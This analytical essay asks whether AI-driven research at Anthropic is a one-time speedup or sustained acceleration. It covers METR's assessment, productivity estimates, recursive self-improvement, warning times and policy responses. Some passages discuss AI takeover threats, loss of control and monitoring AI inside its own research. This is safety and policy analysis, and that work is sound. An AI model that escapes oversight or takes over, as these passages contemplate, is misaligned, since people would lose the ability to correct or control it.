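| Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow | AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects |

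An unusually slow baseline could explain much of the apparent speedup. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was 20% slower than normal, its recent pace is only about 1.5 times normal.

METR also looked for limits on further progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more.

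### Criticisms of the assessment

Critics have complained about the redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors by providing "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable defence of keeping research methods secret, but it means the public has to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

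Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, raises a different objection in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI systems also use inference compute when they write code, design experiments, create training data or analyse results. Leading companies have greatly increased their inference compute for this work since METR's baseline period.

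If Anthropic uses the extra inference compute to run AI researchers, that compute is part of how AI speeds up research, so the objection doesn't rule out AI as a cause. The speedup is more likely to last if better models do more research with the same compute than if it comes entirely from running more copies. In the second case, the pace of research would depend on rapidly growing spending on inference, and could fall back once that spending stopped growing. METR saw figures on Anthropic's spending on AI agents, but its public findings don't show how much of the speedup comes from each source.

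Recent growth in experiment compute could also account for some of the speedup, because more trial runs can produce better algorithms even if neither people nor AI systems become better at research. METR found no imminent shortage of experiment compute, but that finding does not establish how much the recent growth contributed.

Anthropic's announcements add little independent evidence. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met its internal threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" rather than on current ones. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had probably not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)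 considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. These disagreements are about whether a speedup is large enough to meet a threshold, and they could arise whether the pace was steady or still rising.

### How three trajectories can fit the same scores

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year. The same average would result from a steady pace of 1.9 times the old rate, a pace that rose evenly from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate, or a year at the old rate plus a one-time jump worth 0.9 years of progress.

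Individual model scores contain more information than an average, but a few of them may still not settle the matter. Suppose that a developer's score stands at 100 and has been rising by one point a month. Its next three models finish training seven, eight and nine months later, and each score has a measurement error of about two points. There are three possible explanations:

- A level jump added 8 points before the first new model, and progress then continued at one point a month.
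- The pace doubled immediately to two points a month.
- The pace started at one point a month and rose by a quarter of a point every month.

| Months later | Measured score | Level jump | One-time speedup | Sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 114 | 115 | 114 | 113.1 |
| 8 | 115 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 9 | 118 | 117 | 118 | 119.1 |
| 12 | | 120 | 124 | 130 |
| 18 | | 126 | 136 | 158.5 |

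All three curves come within about one point of every measured score, well within the error. A score from one more model at month 12 would probably rule out at least one of them. By month 18, their predictions are so far apart that even a poor measurement would be enough to identify the right curve.

Anthropic's three unreleased models also finished training within a few months of one another. METR had more data than the imaginary developer, because it also had many older scores, including some from after October 2025. But evidence that the pace is rising would have to come from the newest models, which cover a short period.

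Estimates of Anthropic's speedup have risen over time. The company estimated at least 1.5-fold in September and then 1.7-fold for Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9-fold in November. This rise is only weak evidence of continuing acceleration, because all three estimates fall within METR's confidence interval and may not use the same method.

The public ECI trend steepened in 2024, and Anthropic's internal AECI trend steepened after October 2025. These may be two separate speedups. A series of one-time speedups can look like sustained acceleration on a graph, even without a feedback loop. The 2024 speedup seems to have come from a new way of training and using models, so it is poor evidence for such a loop. Anthropic's later speedup is better evidence if METR is right about the role of AI.

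### Why eight times as much code is not eight times as much research

Another way to look for acceleration is to measure how much AI helps researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this could mean for research as a whole.

Researchers also read, think, discuss ideas and interpret experiments. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. With the Cobb-Douglas function, the increase in a researcher's output is then:

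8^0.5 = 2.83

More productive researchers still need compute for their experiments. Kwa borrows Greenblatt's rough estimate that the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. With compute unchanged, this gives:

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

An eightfold increase in code might make research 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

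The middle figure depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other tasks, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding far more productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, each hour must become 23 times as productive, which saves so much time that total output still rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase. With an elasticity of 3, each hour of coding becomes 4.2 times as productive, and total output rises 3.07-fold.

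Kwa can also rule out bottlenecks as severe as those in the strictest version of Benjamin Jones's model. In that version, instant coding could at most double researchers' output, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much code.

His calculation probably still overstates the benefit. AI may speed up routine code more than the code on which important experiments depend. Allowing for this lowers the gain in researcher output to a factor of between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write longer programs. In an earlier METR experiment, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same functions, the eightfold increase becomes about 4.4-fold, and researcher output rises by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08.

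Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues now build tools to display the steps of a project, or redo all of its statistics for a single check, because AI makes this easy. However, the calculation leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding. If AI raised productivity on those tasks by a factor of 1.3, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

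Applying his simplest formulas to earlier quarters gives a rough history of how much AI was helping.

| Period | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher output | Pace of research with compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

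These figures show AI's contribution still rising in mid-2026, though more slowly in the latest quarter. They do not show whether it will level off, as it would if the speedup were a one-time gain arriving in stages.

Staff surveys suggest an even steeper rise. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold gain in output in March, and by October users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because the surveys were informal Slack polls that employees answered with little effort. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had much less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff, but the result shows how far people can misjudge their own speed.

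Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a stricter standard for such claims. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research doubts that AI was helping this much.

Even with an accurate survey, the effect on research would be uncertain. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the fourfold one. This implies that the pace is proportional to labour raised to the power of about 0.19, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55.

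| Gain in researcher productivity | Pace of research, power of 0.19 | Pace of research, power of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 40 times | 2.0 times | 7.6 times |

The October survey could therefore support a speedup smaller than METR's estimate or one twice as large.

Engineers outside Anthropic report smaller gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical participant estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They reported a threefold increase in speed. Value can rise less than speed if people spend the extra time on less important tasks. Participants also expected the gain in value to grow more slowly in the coming year, which fits a speedup that is levelling off better than one that is about to accelerate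 sharply. These forecasts are guesses, and most participants do not build frontier models.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball argues that people often confuse two kinds of recursive self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

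Ball accepts that METR found good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people often specified them, following goals set by human managers. Anthropic's employees similarly told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

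Ball's distinction is useful for judging how much control people have over AI development, but it does not determine how quickly AI improves. If human researchers approve every experiment, but each new model helps them enough that the next advance takes 20% less time, the recursion is weak but the acceleration is sustained. An AI system that designs its successor entirely alone, which is strong recursion, produces no speedup if it takes as long as the human team it replaced.

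The calculations by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues do not depend on autonomy either, since they concern how much research output increases as AI improves. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has yet seen. Human approval could still slow research eventually. If a person needs a day to review each result, AI that produces results in minutes spends most of its time waiting. Autonomy would then speed up research by removing the delay, but the research might settle at a new speed.

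### What further data could settle

More scores from new models would help most directly, especially if companies dated each model by the end of its training. Companies sometimes hold models back for months, so release dates can make steady progress look like a jump. Separate trends for models of similar size would also show whether a high score came from better research or from a larger model.

Companies could publish a growth rate for each quarter, with its uncertainty, instead of one average since October 2025. Those rates would show whether the pace had fallen back, held steady or kept rising. A few quarters of data might still be misleading, but the trend should become clear much sooner than it would from occasional public releases.

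Data from each company would need a separate analysis, because combined growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

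When a company that has been improving faster for years takes the lead from a slower one, the best score on a benchmark starts to rise faster without any change in either company's research. Combined revenue can accelerate in the same way. Suppose one company has revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

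Outsiders also cannot tell from scores alone why the pace changed. They need to know how quickly a company's staff and its compute for training, experiments and research inference are growing. If AI labour grows tenfold and the pace barely changes, harder ideas or a shortage of experiments are limiting what the extra labour can achieve. If the pace keeps rising while compute growth stays constant, the feedback loop is probably becoming stronger.

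In March 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the University of Oxford proposed metrics for tracking this kind of automation. The metrics include how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computing, instead of labour. If AI takes over coding but researchers then spend their time checking its work, the amount of code will overstate the gain. Records of how researchers spend their time would reveal this and would also improve Kwa's estimate, which relies on a guess about how much of the job used to be coding.

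Experiments would give better evidence of cause than surveys, but they are becoming harder to run. METR found that it could not carry out a trial in which some developers went without AI, because developers now so strongly prefer working with it. A company could instead randomly assign its research teams either its newest model or an older one and compare their progress over several months. This would measure an essential part of the feedback loop, the effect of one model improvement on research. It would miss benefits that teams share, such as a better algorithm that the whole company adopts.

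McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks. The company has good reason to keep its methods secret, but it could release quarterly AECI growth rates and broad figures on research inputs without explaining how its algorithms work.

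## What the difference means for warning time and safety policy

A government that learns of a dangerous AI capability may need years to pass laws, train inspectors and perhaps pay for vaccine factories. Faster AI research leaves less time for this, even if the pace rises only once.

### Six years of progress between warning and danger

Suppose AI can already help with one step in making a biological weapon, and AI able to help with every step is six years away at the baseline rate of progress. Governments have six years to prepare if the pace stays the same, three if it doubles, and two if it triples. Losing that time is serious, but governments can still plan, because the deadline won't move again as long as the new pace holds.

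Under sustained acceleration, a plan that assumes a constant pace goes out of date. Suppose a warning comes when six years of progress at the original pace remain. The pace has already doubled, so the next year's worth of progress takes six months, and each later year's worth takes 20% less time than the one before. A government that expected the doubled pace to last would plan for 36 months but have about 22.

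| Months since the warning | Years of progress left | Months left in the original plan | Months left at the most recent pace | Months actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 22.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 16.1 |
| 10.8 | 4 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| 14.6 | 3 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 17.7 | 2 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 20.2 | 1 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Regular updates help, but a forecast based on the most recent pace still overestimates the time left at every update. After almost 11 months, it gives 19 more months when only 11 remain.

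AI could also speed up the preparations. Chan and colleagues think that in cybersecurity, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI and keep up with each other. Biology is less favourable because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

Suppose a vaccine programme needs two years of research and two years of manufacturing and distribution, and AI speeds up only the research. If research runs twice as fast, the programme takes three years and finishes just in time. If it runs three times as fast, the programme takes two years and eight months, but the danger arrives after two years. The larger speedup leaves people worse protected, even though it speeds up vaccine research as much as other research. In the accelerating example, manufacturing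 and distribution alone take longer than the 22 months available.

A one-time speedup could be dangerous enough to justify new policies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's investigation of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. More labour has already sped up research, and a shortage of chips has not cancelled the gain. He thinks this rules out the most severe bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he thinks society could not handle that.

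He gives no argument for this last claim, and whether it holds depends on how far away the danger is. If 20 years of progress separated the warning from the danger, a tripled pace would still leave almost seven years, which is long enough to pass laws and build factories. His pessimism is much more plausible if the gap is six years of progress or less.

### Anthropic's threshold

Some AI companies have chosen in advance a level of automation at which they will add safeguards. Anthropic calls its level "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the policy's test as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which means that AI helps Anthropic make two years of progress, at the pre-AI rate, in one year. According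 to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring what AI does inside its own research.

The test is difficult to apply because it counts only AI's contribution. If AI causes 80% of the extra progress when the total pace doubles, AI alone has raised the pace 1.8-fold. The total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to have doubled it. At that pace, governments in the earlier example would have two years and eight months left. Their warning time depends on the total pace, whether the cause is AI, a burst of hiring or a human breakthrough.

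The baseline, by contrast, makes the measured speedup understate the gain over unaided research. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping researchers somewhat. If that help had made research 10% faster, a measured speedup of 1.9 would correspond to about 2.1 times the unaided pace.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research twice. In the first review, of a risk report from February 2026, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

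Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, updated the threshold for the automation of AI research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

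METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because a company's research can double in speed while its models are still too weak or too well controlled to cause a disaster. The doubling mainly means that more dangerous models will come sooner.

The difference between a speedup of 1.97 and one of 2 barely affects warning time, since six years of progress takes only about 17 days longer at the lower pace. Measurement uncertainty matters far more. Brinsa notes that METR's estimate from benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Six years of progress would take 5.5 years at a speedup of 1.1 and 2.1 years at 2.9. Ord puts the speedup at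 about 1.4 after allowing for a one-off gain from the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos, and at that pace the same progress would take 4.3 years.

### After the threshold

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company publicly filed for a share offering on 26 October and filed an amended version on 2 November. In the amended version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had crossed that threshold, but gave no plan for responding and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

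Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The event that is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards is therefore also one of the company's main commercial goals, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company check whether it has happened.

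According to the newsletter essay *2027*, OpenAI's safety documentation of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in the company's category for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released to outside users. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, did not receive the rating. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 43%, compared with 15% for Sol. Training therefore ran about 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's.

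These were short experiments on an H100 chip, so the result is weak evidence about how much Astra speeds up OpenAI's research as a whole. A test of ability can still give earlier warning than Anthropic's measure of pace, because a company can test a model before using it for research but can measure a change in pace only after the research has sped up.

### The same alarm for two trajectories

Either a one-time speedup or sustained acceleration can trigger a twofold threshold, because the threshold is based on the rate of progress. Suppose again that danger is six years of progress away. In one case, the pace doubles at once and stays there. In the other, the pace starts at the baseline, and each year of progress takes 20% less time than the last. For simplicity, assume AI causes the whole speedup in both cases.

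| When the alarm goes off | Time left after a one-time doubling | Time left under sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the current pace is at least twice the baseline | 3 years | 9 months |
| Once the past 12 months contain two years of progress | 2 years | Under 6 months |

The alarm comes late under acceleration because AI has already made four of the six years of progress before the pace passes twice the baseline. Waiting for a full year of evidence uses up much of what is left. The pace just before the alarm would be more informative than the alarm itself. If it had risen from 1.25 times the baseline to 1.56 and then 1.95, a company should act without waiting for it to reach 2.

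A threshold can also miss a speedup that matters. A permanent rise to 1.9 times the baseline would never trigger it, but would cut six years of warning to less than 3.2. The LessWrong post notes that Anthropic's August report showed capabilities rising faster than a straight line, even though the company judged that the threshold had not been met. To detect acceleration, a company therefore needs to track changes in the rate as well as set a limit on the rate itself.

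Publishing the results takes further time. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date to which its conclusions applied. Anthropic had finished training two newer models by then. At a doubled pace, 16 weeks bring more than seven months of progress. The same delay would matter much more in an explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months. A review 16 weeks out of date would then be about three years of progress behind.

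### Slowing down, oversight and stopping

Noah Smith, who expects the present pace of progress to be enough to produce godlike AI, doubts that slowing down would help against an intelligence explosion. Halving the pace might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, which he considers too small a gain for anyone who expects a catastrophe. He thinks safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. In his view, only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he does not believe a halt is possible. He cites the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation's competitive advantages were so great that if one country banned it, another would achieve it first.

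Smith accepts that slowing down might work if progress is steady, because safety research would have time to catch up. A one-time speedup is steady progress at a higher rate, so his objection to slowing down doesn't apply in that case. If the pace has doubled, halving it restores the full six years of warning.

Smith's objection is also too strong for some kinds of acceleration. Five extra years would be enough for the vaccine programme in the earlier example, so their value depends on how much people can prepare before an explosion starts. Slowing down could still help once an explosion had started, if it was gradual. In the example with 22 months of warning, halving the pace throughout would give 44. A government could instead hold AI progress at twice the baseline, which would give 36 months, but it would have to keep tightening its restrictions. By the last year of progress, it would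 be holding back about two thirds of the pace companies could otherwise reach. Smith's objection is most persuasive if the explosion is too sudden for any government to tighten its rules in time.

Dean Ball is more concerned with who controls the research than with how fast it goes. He supports laws that keep people in real control of AI companies, and he would require the largest developers to:

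- admit outside evaluators to their development teams
- disclose worrying incidents, even if they caused no harm
- maintain strong cybersecurity
- publish their safety practices and undergo audits of whether they follow them

He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban could prevent advances in medicine and materials, and would take away tools that safety researchers use to monitor AI agents and study how models work.

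These proposals make sense after a one-time speedup, and Ball himself expects AI assistance to raise the risks considerably over the coming year. His case against a ban weakens if the pace keeps rising while people remain formally in charge. Someone who has a week to review a model's research today might have a day next year, and could approve work that nobody has properly understood. Audits would help only if companies had to wait for the results.

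Mowshowitz thinks the speedup is a reason for the leading companies to stop, which they could do themselves or governments could force them to do. He wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report. He knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he thinks building it that soon would probably kill everyone. But he also warns against plans that work only if the decisive events come in 2027. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

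Dates that close rely heavily on further acceleration, but the case for stopping doesn't have to. If superintelligence is three years of progress away, doubling the pace leaves 18 months, which is probably too little time to solve a problem that nobody has a convincing plan for. If it is 20 years of progress away, the same pace leaves ten years, which allows more time to try Ball's measures first. Someone who expects present safety methods to work would have little reason to support stopping in either case. Ball and Mowshowitz therefore disagree more about the remaining distance and the state of safety research than about whether the pace will keep rising.

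### Preparing for both outcomes

Researchers at competing companies support some of the same preparations for an intelligence explosion. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic contributed to the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and restrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Many of these recommendations would also help after a single speedup.

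| Recommendation | Use after a one-time speedup | What changes under sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on research automation for governments and auditors | Officials learn how large the speedup is and whether it lasts | Annual or quarterly reports soon become too slow |
| Outside evaluation before companies use a model internally | Evaluators can find problems before the model helps build its successor | Evaluators have less time with each new model |
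| Limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period | Governments can recover some of the lost warning time | The same limit requires steadily stronger restrictions |
| Emergency plans for job losses, conflict or loss of control | Officials can revise plans as events unfold | Officials have to agree beforehand on when to act |

The reports would include the share of research that AI produces and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. This is much of the information outsiders need to tell a one-time speedup from the start of an explosion. Companies would not have to publish it, and Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold it from a government auditor bound to secrecy than from the public. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agrees that reviewers with more access can form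 a clearer picture.

Limits on progress are more controversial because they give governments a lot of power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. They also want ways to verify international agreements and to pause particular research workloads in data centers. These tools take time to build, so governments would need to start before knowing whether the pace would keep rising.

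The recommendations about the balance of power depend most on acceleration. Suppose one company is three months behind another on the same path. If progress is twice as fast as the baseline, the leader is ahead by six months of progress at the baseline rate. If it is ten times as fast, the lead is two and a half years, perhaps enough for a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare. Chan and colleagues fear that a rival state might attack first to prevent such an advantage, and they recommend that countries share incident reports, negotiate limits on the most dangerous systems and rehearse such a crisis in war games.
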